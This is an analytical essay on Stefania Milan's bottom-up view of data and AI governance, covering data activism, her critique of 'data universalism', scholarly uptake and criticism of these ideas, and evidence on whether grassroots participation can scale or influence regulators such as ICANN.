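# Stefania Milan's bottom-up view of AI and data governance: influence and criticism

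## Milan's concepts and the case for acting from below

Stefania Milan is Professor of Critical Data Studies at the University of Amsterdam and studies how citizens and civil society groups use, contest and try to govern data systems. She was a media activist in the 1990s, and in *Social movements and their technologies* (2013) she wrote about low-power radio stations and radical internet projects that activists built for their movements. The European Research Council has since funded two large projects under her leadership: DATACTIVE (2015–2021), on how people respond to mass data collection, and DATAGOV, on government through data systems, which held its kick-off events in Amsterdam in March 2026. She has held her chair since 2022, according to Academia Europaea's *Stefania Milan*, and joined the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences in 2025.

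Milan believes that the people whom data systems sort and serve should help shape those systems, alongside states and companies. Sceptics doubt that grassroots action scales, that it reaches regulators often enough to matter, and that it has much to offer technical AI safety, the research on making AI systems behave as intended and testing whether they do.

### Data activism

Datafication is the conversion of more and more of social life into digital data that someone can collect, analyse and act on. It now extends to personal health, friendships, public administration and policing. In *The Alternative Epistemologies of Data Activism*, Milan and the media scholar Lonneke van der Velden (2016) argued that it had also given rise to a new kind of politics. By "data activism" they mean the practices by which citizens use data for political ends or resist its mass collection. Other scholars had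 already used the term, usually for one kind of activity, such as the work of civic hackers who want government to run better. Milan and van der Velden deliberately defined it more broadly. In their definition, data activists act on datafication through technology and mobilise, but even one person who encrypts her private messages counts as mobilising.

Data activism covers two kinds of activist that most observers had treated separately. Proactive data activists see the growing supply of data as an opportunity, and gather, request, analyse and publish it to expose injustice or argue for change. Reactive data activists see mass collection as a threat and respond with encryption, anonymity networks or obfuscation (feeding the collector misleading data). Proactive groups sometimes cooperate with state bodies or companies, which reactive groups tend to regard as adversaries.

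Milan and van der Velden use one concept for both kinds of activist because both are responding to the same change and both assume that information has the power to shape social reality. Both also borrow a hands-on approach from hacker culture, with ordinary users learning the technology instead of leaving it to experts. The same group can publish data one month and hide it the next, so a researcher who studies only encryption, or only open data, will misread people who do both. In the interview *Actualize your Imagination as Narrative and as Infrastructure* (Milan and Minichbauer, 2018), Milan called the two forms "two sides of the same coin".

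The 2016 paper opens with three cases. In 2012 doctors diagnosed the Italian hacker and artist Salvatore Iaconesi with brain cancer. From his hospital bed he converted his medical data into a form that non-experts could read, put it online and invited anyone to send him a cure. More than half a million people sent advice or emotional support to the project, which he named La Cura. In the same year Eliot Higgins, an unemployed British finance worker, began to identify weapons in YouTube videos of the Syrian war, and in 2014 he founded Bellingcat, a platform for self-taught investigators who work from publicly available material. The third case is CameraV, a mobile app from the Guardian Project, a software group. The app records metadata alongside a photograph or video, so that the footage might be accepted as evidence in court, and keeps the footage encrypted on the user's phone.

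Milan and van der Velden class La Cura and Bellingcat as proactive, because Iaconesi opened up closed medical knowledge and Higgins took over methods that normally belong to intelligence services. They class CameraV as both proactive and reactive. CameraV is therefore the main support for a continuum, since a single tool both produces evidence and protects the witness who made it. La Cura and Bellingcat would fit just as well into a theory of proactive activism alone, and none of the three is purely reactive. Milan and van der Velden presented the concept cautiously, as a working hypothesis that had yet to be tested in fieldwork, and noted that activists seldom describe themselves as data activists. They also left open the hard question of how activists decide what counts as relevant and true data.

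Milan (2024) later reworked the pair in *Resistance in the data-driven society*, distinguishing "defensive" from "productive" resistance and reviewing six tactics: self-defence, subversion, avoidance, literacy, counter-imagination and advocacy campaigning.

Milan and her Amsterdam colleague Davide Beraldo had already drawn a different distinction in *From Data Politics to the Contentious Politics of Data* (2019), between data as the stakes of a struggle and data as part of its repertoire. Data is the stakes when, for example, campaigners fight a biometric register. It is part of the repertoire, meaning the stock of tools activists use, when it serves some other cause. Bellingcat's early work fits the second category because it used videos to investigate the war in Syria. This distinction differs from the proactive–reactive one, since people who lobby a ministry to release its spending records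 are proactive even though data is what they are fighting over. It also helps in judging success, which depends on whether the rules or practices of data collection changed in the first case and whether the other cause gained anything in the second.

### Data universalism and the South(s)

Most of the activists in these early examples lived in rich democracies, and so did most of the scholars who wrote about datafication. In *Big Data from the South(s)* (2019), Milan and Emiliano Treré, a media scholar then at Cardiff University, criticized their own field on these grounds. They call the habit of treating datafication as the same everywhere "data universalism," a term they adapted from Anita Say Chan. In her 2013 book on efforts to "network" Peru, Chan attacked "digital universalism," the tendency to treat technological development in the global South as a late copy of Silicon Valley. She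 found that people in Peru's supposed periphery did much more than copy a future that others had imagined for them.

Milan and Treré mainly criticize data universalism for being "asocial and ahistorical", because it presents technology as if it operated outside history and outside any particular society, economy or culture. Scholars who start from liberal democracies tend to assume representative institutions, the rule of law and citizens who are used to taking part in public affairs. An undocumented migrant whose fingerprints enter a European border database can rely on few of these things. The same is true of a Mapuche community in Chile that lives under surveillance drones while it opposes corporate use of its land. An account of datafication that takes those protections for granted will miss much of what happens to them.

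In place of universalism they propose five "conceptual operations", which amount to instructions for researchers. One is to drop the universal reading and pursue epistemic justice, by which they mean active work against the inequality that keeps some people's knowledge from counting. Another is to treat the South as plural. They define "the South(s)" as places and groups that suffer or resist injustice, including some inside rich countries. In a note, they concede that this definition carries risks, such as false equivalence between very different kinds of oppression. They also ask scholars to engage with decolonial thought, the largely Latin American tradition that puts colonial history at the centre of how knowledge gets made. They want this engagement to be critical because they fear a simple reversal in which everything modern is bad and everything traditional is good.

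The remaining two operations return to activism. Milan and Treré want agency at the centre of research, so that scholars study what people do with data before they study the data. They follow Jesús Martín-Barbero, a Spanish-Colombian philosopher who shifted media research from broadcasters to the homes, bars and squares where people interpreted what they saw for themselves. Finally, they ask researchers to take up the ways of imagining data that emerge in the Souths, to counter the resignation they see even among activists, many of whom now regard surveillance as inevitable.

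The paper sets out a programme but offers few findings of its own to support it. Its best safeguard is Milan and Treré's concession that processes in the South often look just like those in the North. They insist that researchers investigate differences instead of assuming them. Researchers can therefore test the claim country by country, and DATAGOV is partly an attempt to do so.

### From grassroots policy to governance by data infrastructure

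"Governance from below" describes Milan's position but is not her own label for it. It means that affected people and civil society, as well as states and companies, shape rules and technologies. In an early work, *At the margins of Internet governance*, Hintz and Milan (2009) wrote of a "bottom-up approach to policy-making" that puts the people directly affected by a policy at the centre.

Arne Hintz and Milan reached that phrase through email interviews with members of eight radical technology groups in Europe, held around the time of the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum of 2007. A typical group was half a dozen volunteers who ran web servers, email and mailing lists for other activists. A third of the interviewees asked to send their answers encrypted. Most wanted no part in official forums, and Hintz and Milan concluded that inviting more people into existing meetings would not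 be enough. Institutions would have to create new mechanisms to suit groups that reject leaders and representatives. They also criticized the groups' faith in self-regulation, which overlapped with what industry wanted and would leave influence with a few technical experts. The interviewees were also mostly men. "Below" in this founding study therefore meant a skilled minority, and it is unclear how far such a minority can speak for everyone else a policy affects.

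Milan later distinguished two ways of acting from below in the interview with Minichbauer. Reformist activists accept the existing rules in order to change policy from inside. Her example is a pirate radio station in the United States whose migrant listeners feared that its illegality would draw the authorities to them. The station's founders became lobbyists and helped win a 2011 law on low-power broadcasting. Prefigurative activists ignore the institutions and start building the alternative immediately. When a European Union directive required internet providers to store records of their users' communications, several activist providers refused to keep logs, and some moved their servers to other countries, such as Iceland. Milan counts both approaches as politics, so her position is broader than a call for better public consultation.

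Milan's early work was hopeful about what technology made possible. When the University of Amsterdam (2022) announced her appointment, she still spoke of the "self-organisation, emancipation and autonomy" that digital infrastructure opens up. Her recent writing is less hopeful. In *Talking to Machines*, Milan (2024) describes "governance by data infrastructure", a form of rule that states and companies exercise through systems such as digital identity, biometrics and automated welfare checks. These systems take over tasks that officials once performed, which shifts power from public bodies and users to the designers, standards organisations and vendors who build and sell them.

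Her opening case is SyRI, a system Dutch authorities used between 2014 and 2020 to give people on public assistance a risk score for fraud, without their knowledge, by drawing on 17 databases. Milan adds that it flagged people with foreign surnames or dual citizenship among recipients of child welfare support. Here she appears to merge SyRI with a separate Dutch scandal, in which the tax authority's own risk model counted foreign nationality against parents who claimed childcare benefits. Her main point still holds, because SyRI did secretly score people using linked databases.

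Two further mechanisms make such systems hard to reverse. Officials can extend them to new purposes. For example, a digital identity introduced as proof of who someone is can become necessary for a bank account, healthcare or food subsidies. People also lose the ability to opt out, as parents and pupils have found with school software. Milan sees the result as a loss of "citizen agency", which she understands as something people exercise together when they make sense of the world in order to act in it. People grouped by an algorithm for their predicted similarity have no occasion to do this, because they never meet and may not know that the group exists.

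DATAGOV, which has a grant of 2.5 million euros according to the University of Amsterdam, studies this form of rule in the European Union, Brazil, India and South Africa. The choice of countries follows from the critique of universalism, and CORDIS's *Navigating governance in a data-driven world*, the European Commission's public record, lists a break with "Western" universalistic assumptions among the project's aims. Milan's team asks how regulatory data systems affect citizenship, state sovereignty and inequality, partly using participatory methods from citizen science. The plan named biometrics, digital identity and health technology. According to the University of Amsterdam's *DATAGOV Kick-off at Framer Framed* (2026), the team had added education technology by the public launch on 27 March 2026.

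### The argument in steps

Milan's strongest case is spread over these works, and it has two factual premises that do different jobs.

The first is that people who live under a data system know things about it that its designers and regulators miss. The best evidence in Milan's writing is the sociologist Steven Epstein's study of HIV patients and clinical trials, which she and van der Velden retell. Researchers wanted participants who had taken no earlier medicines. Patients objected that hardly anyone with the disease met that condition, so the trials did not reflect the real world, and that trials were one of the few routes to treatment. Eventually the researchers took their argument seriously. Milan's research group now makes a stronger claim. At its workshop of 26 March 2026, announced in the University of Amsterdam's *Governance by Data Infrastructure* (2026), the organisers set citizens'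 experiential data "on par with institutional and technical expertise". Epstein's study does not fully support this, because the patients prevailed by combining their experience with technical knowledge, after teaching themselves the scientific literature.

The second premise, about power, is that data systems distribute benefits, suspicion and control whether or not anyone intended it. SyRI is one example, and SISBÉN, Colombia's system for selecting poor households for social programmes, is another. On Milan's account, successive versions of SISBÉN looked for inconsistencies in population records and so reduced the number of people who could claim, and poverty became a problem of technical design rather than a political one.

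The conclusion also requires a democratic principle that Milan mostly takes for granted, that people subject to power should have some say in how others exercise it. If so, affected people should help to shape data systems. The premise about knowledge adds that the systems would work better if they did, but the democratic reason doesn't depend on it. That reason would still hold if a welfare office already knew everything its claimants know, and claimants with no special insight into the statistical design of a risk score could still demand a say over whether to have the score at all. The argument doesn't settle how much say affected people should have, through which body, or who may speak for them. Milan gives part of an answer when she casts data activists as "translators" who can explain complex systems to laypeople, but being able to explain a system to people doesn't make activists their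 representatives.

### AI as distinct from data

Milan has written rather little about AI as a subject of its own. She has closely studied one family of AI systems, the personalisation algorithms that companies such as Facebook use to tailor what each user sees. In their editorial *Latin American Perspectives on Datafication and Artificial intelligence*, Treré and Milan (2021) almost always mention AI alongside datafication and make the same point about both, that the technology reaches people across the globe but "lands distinctly in different societies".

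Milan's most specific remarks are about machine learning. She observes that authorities need it to make sense of data scattered over many platforms, and that it makes their decisions harder to inspect. Following the political geographer Louise Amoore, she adds that deep learning generates new thresholds for what counts as good or normal, as well as applying existing categories to people, and that citizens rarely have a say in these thresholds. She also objects to developers building such systems by trial and error, since the people they experiment on are often the ones the system was supposed to help and can seldom obtain redress.

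Milan's statements from 2025 and 2026 are consistent with this view. The DATAGOV plan on CORDIS mentions generative AI once, as something that, like the pandemic, speeds up the spread of data infrastructure. Milan held a visiting chair in Belgium in 2025–26, and Hasselt University's *Governing by Data Infrastructure* (2025) announced her inaugural lecture there as an account of political power embedded in "data, code, platforms, and standards". Hasselt University's *The Datafied Citizen* (2026), which announces her lecture on citizenship, lists facial recognition, welfare scoring and digital identity, and discusses what it means to act as a citizen when people elsewhere have designed the systems. Hasselt University's *Inequality by Design?* (2026) is about people whom datasets misclassify or leave out, and how algorithmic systems turn social difference into technical error. None of these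 three announcements uses the term "AI". Milan treats AI as part of the infrastructure through which states and companies govern, and she asks who controls that infrastructure and whom it sorts.

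## How other scholars adopted and revised the concepts

In spring 2026, Crossref, a registry where publishers record their articles and reference lists, showed 162 works citing Milan and van der Velden's 2016 paper on data activism. Milan and Treré's 2019 paper on data universalism seems to have spread faster. By December 2023, in under five years, it had 174 citations in Scopus, a commercial database of scholarly literature. That put it joint tenth among the 904 English-language journal articles that Becerra, Mezzadra and Gambino (2025) collected for *Mapeando la datificación*, all with "datafication" or "datafied" in the title, abstract or keywords. The comparison between the two papers is rough because their totals come from different databases and years.

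The leading article, José van Dijck's 2014 critique of the belief in objective quantification, had 999 citations, compared with 174 for Milan's in tenth place. Becerra and colleagues also ranked the works cited most often by the 904 articles themselves. Nothing by Milan is in that top ten, where the last entry is a book with 45 mentions. So at most about 45 of the 174 citations can have come from within this literature, and the rest must be from books, work in other languages or articles on neighbouring subjects. These figures are approximate because software extracted the references from inconsistently formatted lists. Van Dijck's article was also mentioned only 120 times within the collection. Still, it looks as if scholars of datafication know Milan's work well but usually start from someone else's.

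Limiting the search to English and Scopus is awkward when the idea is about the South. Becerra and colleagues, who work mostly in Argentina, point out that Latin American journals often lack the resources to get into Scopus. Their language filter would have excluded their own article, which is in Spanish. Counts like these also give a passing mention the same weight as a full application, and they miss activists who take up an idea without publishing anything about it.

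Becerra and colleagues also use the concept. They found that scholars in Britain, the United States and the Netherlands dominate the field, and that Brazil and South Africa were the only Southern countries they could identify among the main producers. They cite Milan and Treré to explain that this matters because theories built on American and European cases may not hold elsewhere. The one article about the South on their list of most-cited papers came from Amsterdam and Cardiff, which tends to support the article's own criticism.

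### Latin American data activism

Milan and Treré began gathering an audience before they published their data universalism paper. They launched the Big Data from the South Initiative, or BigDataSur, in July 2017 with a one-day event in Cartagena, Colombia, for about 50 academics and activists. A blog followed in October, and its first post, by the two founders, also appeared in Spanish and Portuguese. Anita Say Chan, whose concept of "digital universalism" they had adapted, joined them as an editor and led three panels at a Latin American studies conference in 2018. The network's main academic product was a 2019 special issue of *Television & New Media*, with the data universalism paper as its lead article.

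Much of the early uptake in media studies comes from the journal issue that Milan and Treré edited. Its contributors were responding to the editors' agenda, so their work is weaker evidence of influence than the same work would be in an unconnected journal.

One of the articles, by Jean-Marie Chenou and Carolina Cepeda-Másmela, applies the idea of data activism to #NiUnaMenos ("not one woman less"), the feminist movement against the killing of women that began in Argentina. Leslie, Katell and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice*, summarise it as a study of the movement and of the national index of sexist violence created in Argentina in 2016. In Beraldo and Milan's terms, data here is part of the repertoire, because the women behind the index used figures to show the extent of the violence they wanted to end. The case extends proactive data activism well beyond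 the hackers and self-taught investigators of the 2016 paper. But #NiUnaMenos is best known for mass street protests, so "data activism" describes only part of what it did.

María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord, who had earlier studied Latin American campaigns over broadcasting, took the general concept from Milan and van der Velden in *Between Data Capitalism and Data Citizenship* (2019) and added their own division of Latin American groups by their goals and where they act. Social data activists collect and publish data to document problems such as police violence, environmental disasters and femicide. Data rights activists want rules on how states and companies produce, protect and manage data. They work on free access to culture, the preservation of digital heritage, public access to information, and civil rights online such as privacy.

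This is close to the distinction between data as repertoire and data as stakes, which Beraldo and Milan published in the same year. It fits less well with the distinction between proactive and reactive data activism. Data rights activism includes both Argentina's Bibliohack project, which builds low-cost scanners to put books online, and the lawyers and campaigners who go to court over personal data. Milan and van der Velden would call the first proactive and might well call the second reactive, but Segura and Waisbord group them together because both make claims about rights.

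They also see data rights activism as a continuation of older Latin American movements for communication rights, whose members demanded access and diversity in broadcasting long before anyone spoke of datafication. That history helps explain why the region's activists turned so readily to legislatures, where they contributed to several laws. In the 2016 paper, by contrast, data activism grows out of hacker culture and open-source investigation.

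The typology's weakness is its breadth. Segura and Waisbord count local chapters of the Wikimedia Foundation, free software groups, fact-checking sites and the reporters on the Panama Papers as data activists, which stretches an already broad term to cover almost any public-spirited work with digital information. A category that wide is useful for mapping who is active in a region, but it does little to explain why some of these groups succeed and others fail.

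### Data justice and decolonial AI

The review by Leslie and colleagues is the most prominent use of Milan and Treré's work in AI ethics. The Alan Turing Institute in London produced it for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, with help from 12 partner organisations, most of them in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The review ends each theme with questions for researchers, policymakers, developers and affected communities, so it was one way academic concepts could reach people who build or regulate AI.

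In their discussion of colonialism and AI, Leslie and colleagues repeat Milan and Treré's call to shift attention from datafication to the communities that resist it, and adopt their plural definition of the South. They also ask researchers whether their own work reinforces a crude opposition between North and South. They take their examples of resistance, including #NiUnaMenos and a Mexican database of murdered women, from Milan and Treré's paper.

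This is more than a passing citation, but the borrowed material plays a limited part in the argument. For AI itself, Leslie and colleagues draw on Shakir Mohamed and his co-authors, whose 2020 paper on "algorithmic coloniality" describes how algorithms can reproduce colonial relations of power. Leslie and colleagues also present all the borrowed cases as efforts to combat "data colonialism", a term the media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias use for the extraction of value from human life through data, which they regard as a new stage of colonialism. The label fits #NiUnaMenos poorly, since its members were fighting violence against women and used data to do so. Segura and Waisbord also reject the label. They argue that colonialism is unthinkable without physical force, and that clicking on a company's terms of service is nothing like submitting to the Spanish conquest.

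Decolonial research on computing predates Milan and Treré's contribution. In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, Couldry and Mejias trace it back to work on "postcolonial computing" in 2010 and to Syed Mustafa Ali's "decolonial computing", which he first presented in 2014. They treat Milan and Treré's 2019 special issue as one of several converging strands and credit it mainly for the articles it carried, including one of their own. Couldry and Mejias had begun their own project in January 2016 and first presented it in Colombia in July 2017, at the conference that the first BigDataSur event was attached to. For them, Milan and Treré provided a place to meet and publish more than a theory. They admit that their survey reflects the perspective of their own work, but they had little reason to play down an issue in which they had published.

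More recent papers reach similar views from other sources. In *Reclaiming data science for just geographies*, van Geene, Goncalves and colleagues (2026) object, as Milan and Treré would, that universities teach data science with Western examples and methods as if these applied everywhere. But van Geene and colleagues take their account of colonial data extraction from Couldry and Mejias, and draw on the anthropologist Arturo Escobar for the idea that many systems of knowledge should coexist. Milan and Treré also draw on Escobar in their later work, so shared reading probably explains much of the resemblance.

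Milan and Treré's influence can be hard to trace. Mollema's (2024) paper on decolonising AI, *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, defines the global South as a "plural entity" that includes oppressed groups inside rich countries. It puts the phrase in quotation marks and cites a 2020 work by Arun, but Milan and Treré had used the same two words for the same idea in 2019. Mollema may well have taken the wording from them indirectly, through Arun, and citation counts would not show this. Mollema also draws on the sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos, who had described the South in similar terms by 2014, so the underlying idea is not Milan and Treré's alone.

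### Essentialism about the South

Segura and Waisbord agree with Milan and Treré on the main point and provide some of the better evidence for it. They note that Latin American states never built the large systems for collecting data on their populations that North American and European governments developed over the past half century for welfare, defence and intelligence. Companies there had no comparable tradition of gathering consumer records. Only 54.4 percent of the region's population used the internet in 2015. Scholars who expect surveillance in Latin America to work as it does in the United States are therefore assuming an infrastructure that is partly missing.

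Segura and Waisbord worry that scholars who have shown that datafication differs in the South may begin to treat "the South" as having an essence, as though it were by nature a place of resistance and alternative knowledge. They insist that it contains control as well as resistance, like anywhere else. Activism there is not necessarily different from activism in the North either. The data rights groups they describe argue from international law that grew out of European and American ethical and political traditions. Many are national chapters of international organisations, and they use much the same tactics as their Northern counterparts. Segura and Waisbord call this activism "omnivore" in its choice of ideas. They suggest that a distinctly regional theory and practice might emerge later, once indigenous, rural and poorer people have better internet access. This implies that the Latin American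 data activism scholars now study is largely the work of people who already have good internet access.

Milan and Treré were aware of some of this, as their 2019 note on false equivalence shows. In a 2021 handbook chapter, they added a second term, "the margins", to avoid the "potential reductionism" of a spatial metaphor. They also complained that existing research flattens the differences between marginal groups.

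These concessions answer only part of the objection. The note on false equivalence is about the danger of lumping together people with very different troubles, such as gig workers and refugees, whereas Segura and Waisbord object to giving the whole South a single character. The plural definition avoids the crudest version of that mistake, because the South(s) are no longer a region of the map, but it makes suffering or resisting injustice the test of membership. On a strict reading, people shut out of welfare by India's biometric identity system, Aadhaar, belong to the South(s), but the government that runs it does not. Research that starts from this definition will always find resistance in the South, because the definition excludes the other actors.

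The change to "margins" doesn't help much here, since Milan and Treré describe the margins as places where "data ecologies divergent from the mainstream emerge and thrive". An Argentine privacy group that argues from European legal principles fits that description poorly. Their earlier admission that North and South often look alike is a better answer, provided that researchers establish any difference case by case. Segura and Waisbord ask for much the same thing, so they disagree with Milan and Treré more about vocabulary than about method.

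### Data activism and data-centrism

Andrus, Ghoshal and Dasgupta (2025), in *From Data Activism to Activism in a Time of Data-Centrism*, argue that activists who use data against powerful institutions can end up strengthening data-centrism, both in their own movements and in public debate. Data-centrism is the habit of treating data as the most reliable way of knowing, at the expense of testimony, experience and other evidence. They give a small example from a panel in Seattle in autumn 2022, where McKane Andrus was in the audience. Community leaders explained why residents should not trust data from ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunshots by sound. Later one panelist said "the data doesn't lie" to defend the community's own plan for the money.

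According to Andrus and colleagues, most data activists know that their data is incomplete and treat it as good enough to force a change. They call this attitude "epistemological ambiguity", a term borrowed from a study of Russian activists who mapped infrastructure problems. The pressure to fill the gaps comes from the work itself. Sarah Hamid, an activist against police and prison technology, recalled that her group became obsessed with the blank cells in a spreadsheet and spent a week on them before anyone asked why.

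Andrus and colleagues develop the argument through three cases, chosen because the groups depend on data to different degrees. The social auditors of Cape Town relied on it most. The Social Justice Coalition wanted to show how poor the city's sanitation services were in Khayelitsha, a township of largely informal housing. It obtained official records through information requests and had residents check them against what they found on the ground. In the first audit, residents also compared experiences and came to see the failures as systemic. City officials denied the findings of this audit and the second. For the third, the organisers tried to make the data unassailable. They allowed three days for collection and analysis, and when residents offered political explanations that the figures could not support, those explanations largely dropped out of the discussion until the formal analysis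 was over. One organiser, Rossouw, later wrote that they had perhaps placed too much emphasis on the data and too little on residents' own voices. A network of South African non-profits now warns in a guide of a "Data Trap", in which activists keep improving evidence for officials who have already decided to reject it.

The Anti-Eviction Mapping Project in the San Francisco Bay Area corrected itself earlier. Its first map, in 2013, showed property speculators using a California law meant for landlords leaving the rental business. The speculators bought old buildings, evicted the tenants and sold the flats. Members came to feel that the map left out what eviction was like, so they recorded long interviews with displaced residents and mapped those too. They also built EvictorBook, which lets tenants look up their landlord's eviction history. But the old difficulty has returned in a newer study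 with a regional housing authority. At its launch, the authority's representative said that everyone knew what the problems were, "but we need data to back it up".

The third group, Stop the Sweeps in Seattle, hardly uses data. The city publishes a dashboard on homelessness that counts offers of shelter, "closures" of camps and pounds of debris removed (more than a million in the last quarter of 2023). Members of Stop the Sweeps go to camps before and during clearances, help people move and post what they see. Their posts show a disabled person's mobility aid being thrown away, shelter offers that people could not realistically accept, and residents with nowhere to go. Andrus and colleagues call this generative refusal, meaning that the activists reject the terms of debate set by the city's data and produce a different account from direct experience. The idea comes from Indigenous scholars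 who object to seeking recognition in the colonial state's own terms. Andrus and colleagues add that such activism fits neither half of Beraldo and Milan's distinction, because it targets the policy that the data serves.

The evidence shows that the danger is real, but not how common it is. Andrus and colleagues worked mainly from published material and didn't interview the activists, and they concede that the Seattle case lacks detail about how the group makes decisions. They found no post in which Stop the Sweeps addressed the dashboard directly, so "refusal" is their interpretation of its work and may not be a strategy the group would recognise. They also don't report that its posts reduced the number of clearances. Cape Town's officials rejected careful figures, but they might have dismissed residents' stories even faster. The study is therefore stronger on what data work does inside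 a movement than on which tactics succeed against a city government.

In 2016 Milan and van der Velden described data activism as "an exercise in creating alternative ways of seeing the world". This could mean that activists use data to reach different conclusions from the authorities, or that they change what counts as knowledge. The Cape Town audits clearly did the first, but they changed what counts as knowledge only in the early conversations among neighbours, and the later drive for rigour worked against this. The Bay Area mappers did both, after they noticed what their first map lacked. In Seattle people challenged what counts as knowledge without any data activism in Milan's sense. Data activism can therefore produce alternative ways of knowing, but using data does not guarantee it.

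Milan's own fieldwork had already suggested this. For a 2019 article, Miren Gutiérrez and Milan interviewed data activists and found that only a minority openly challenged the belief that big data gives objective knowledge. Most shared the belief and used it to pursue social change, which Gutiérrez and Milan called the "original sin" of proactive data activism. Andrus and colleagues quote this finding and observe that many of the interviewees seemed to come from established non-profits, where the pressure to produce figures may be stronger than in grassroots groups. Their criticism thus contradicts Milan's earlier hopes but also extends her later work.

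Milan's current group hopes to correct the imbalance with its "experiential data". After the Cape Town audits, Rossouw similarly proposed treating residents' experience as valid data in its own right. Both want to raise the status of experience by calling it data, and Andrus and colleagues would have reason to ask why it needs that label.

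## Whether grassroots action can scale and reach regulators

The activists Milan writes about mostly work in small groups. Sceptics who say such action does not scale can mean that too few people take part, that a method that works in one place fails in another, or that local groups have no effect on systems with millions of users. Each complaint needs its own evidence, most of which comes from researchers who study participation in AI generally rather than Milan's work.

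### Participants, places and large systems

One objection is that a small group cannot speak for everyone a system affects, while a large one loses the close discussion that made its advice useful. OpenAI accepted this trade-off when it funded experiments in public input and asked for "scalable processes" that could run online. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024), a comment on that programme, questions whether the trade-off exists. Drawing on the anthropologist Nick Seaver, it points out that people can be callous in a local meeting and that a process for a large population can be humane.

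Another difficulty is that a project can gain members without sharing control more widely. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) covers 14 open language-model projects, including SpeakLeash, the Polish foundation behind the Bielik models. Its online community has more than 3,500 passive members and 100 active ones. The founders still make the critical decisions about training, while volunteers run other work, such as adapting the models for education.

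Participatory methods depend on local knowledge and trust, so organisers who move to a new city have to start almost from scratch. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a thesis on designing city AI systems with residents, acknowledges that its participants came through the networks of community partners, and that their agreement after small-group discussion depended on who facilitated, how tired people were and whether anyone was willing to dissent. In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) gathered 131 participatory AI projects from around the world and found them concentrated in a few countries. Some of that concentration may come from the search, which relied mainly on English and German web sources, as Mushkani acknowledges.

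The best reply is that commercial AI doesn't spread by itself either. Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024), in *Participation versus scale*, treat scale as a measure of how much someone has invested in moving a system between settings. They acknowledge important differences between commercial and community projects. Companies develop centrally and work with publics they can calculate, whereas community projects are dispersed and their publics define themselves. Companies also tend to value public input for its usefulness, while participatory researchers value it for its own sake. But Young and colleagues regard these tensions as contingent, and argue that participation would spread further if someone funded the infrastructure. *Participatory AI* (2025) repeats the argument and points to projects that have gone beyond small local interventions. The argument is plausible, but nobody has tested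 it with anything like a commercial budget.

Grassroots work could also spread with less effort if it produced something other people can reuse. For *Terms of Care* (2026), researchers worked with three disability organisations on licences that set the communities' own conditions for the use of their data. In principle, any platform could accept such a licence without repeating the workshops. The researchers did not establish whether any platform will, and left that to future work.

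The third complaint, about large systems, is the hardest to answer. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) reviews the ways outsiders can influence foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other developers adapt to particular tasks. These range from rating answers to hunting for weaknesses, and the paper finds that in nearly all of them the developer decides what to do with the input. It calls this limit the "participatory ceiling" and gives two reasons for it. The first is that developers have little incentive to share control, since they answer to shareholders and often bear no liability for downstream harm. The second is that people have no specific subject to be expert in when a model is meant for every purpose. A teacher can judge the risks of a tutoring tool in her own classroom much better than she can rank "being respectful"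 against "conveying clear intentions" as values for a language model.

Suresh and colleagues would therefore move most participation to a middle layer, the "subfloor", which serves one field such as medicine or journalism. Patient groups might pool recordings of different dialects, use them to improve a shared transcription model and audit it for risks their members face. Clinics could then rely on that work when deciding with their patients whether to use the tool, instead of each repeating the same checks. A union or charity could own the results. However, the case studies are hypothetical, and an adapted model inherits the faults of the model it is built on.

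Later evidence fits the idea of a ceiling. In Mushkani's collection, people usually participate in defining the problem or in evaluating or overseeing the system, and less often in developing or training the model. These should be some of the better cases, because Mushkani left out projects with no documented way for participants to influence decisions. Even then, their influence can be impossible to trace. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) examines a project in which residents helped create and label data for an image generator used in planning public space. The project's documents explain how the labels were used in training and evaluation, but they don't link any resident's comment to a specific change in the system or describe any right for the community to pause it.

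### Changing a shared rule

Defenders of Milan's position can answer that a group does not need to grow if it can change a rule that binds a large system. Her own best example is a campaign inside ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's domain names. In *Coding and encoding rights in internet infrastructure*, Milan and ten Oever (2017) followed the campaign through the mailing list of ICANN's main civil society group and their own participation.

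Civil society had held a formal place in ICANN since 1999, but human rights remained a marginal concern for about 15 years. That began to change in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents on mass surveillance by intelligence agencies. In 2014 the Council of Europe published a report on ICANN's responsibility for human rights, and the United States announced that it would give up its oversight of the organisation. ICANN then had to redesign its accountability, which gave human rights advocates an opportunity. They formed a working party, chaired by the free-expression organisation Article 19, and argued their case at successive meetings. Other members resisted because they feared that ICANN's mission would expand, but in May 2016 ICANN adopted a bylaw that commits it to respecting internationally recognised human rights.

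At the time of the study, the civil society group had 118 organisations and 415 individuals as members, a tiny number compared with the people who depend on domain names. The group still changed a rule for a global system, but the resulting rule is weak. It applies only within ICANN's mission and only to rights that existing law requires ICANN to respect. It creates no duty to enforce rights against anyone else, and it could not take effect until the community had agreed how to interpret it.

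The campaigners were also less "grassroots" than the phrase "bottom-up" suggests. The newcomers of 2014 included established organisations such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Access Now, which could pay people to keep attending. Milan and ten Oever concede in a note that ICANN's bottom-up process "does not equal grassroots participation". Both had also taken part in the campaign they were judging, ten Oever as chair of the working party and Milan as a representative of non-commercial users on the council that makes policy for generic domains.

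### Marco Civil and other Latin American laws

National law is a stronger test, because it binds companies and governments that never agreed to take part. In their account of Latin American data activism, Segura and Waisbord list three statutes that civil society helped bring about: Argentina's 2013 law on open access to academic research, Uruguay's 2014 law on free software and open formats, and Brazil's 2014 Marco Civil da Internet, which sets out civil rights online. They also credit activists with contributions to Mexico's digital strategy and Ecuador's open software policy. But they say only that civil society organisations "participated in the process" behind the three statutes, which doesn't show how much activists changed. The list also contains no failed campaigns, so it can't show how often this kind of work succeeds.

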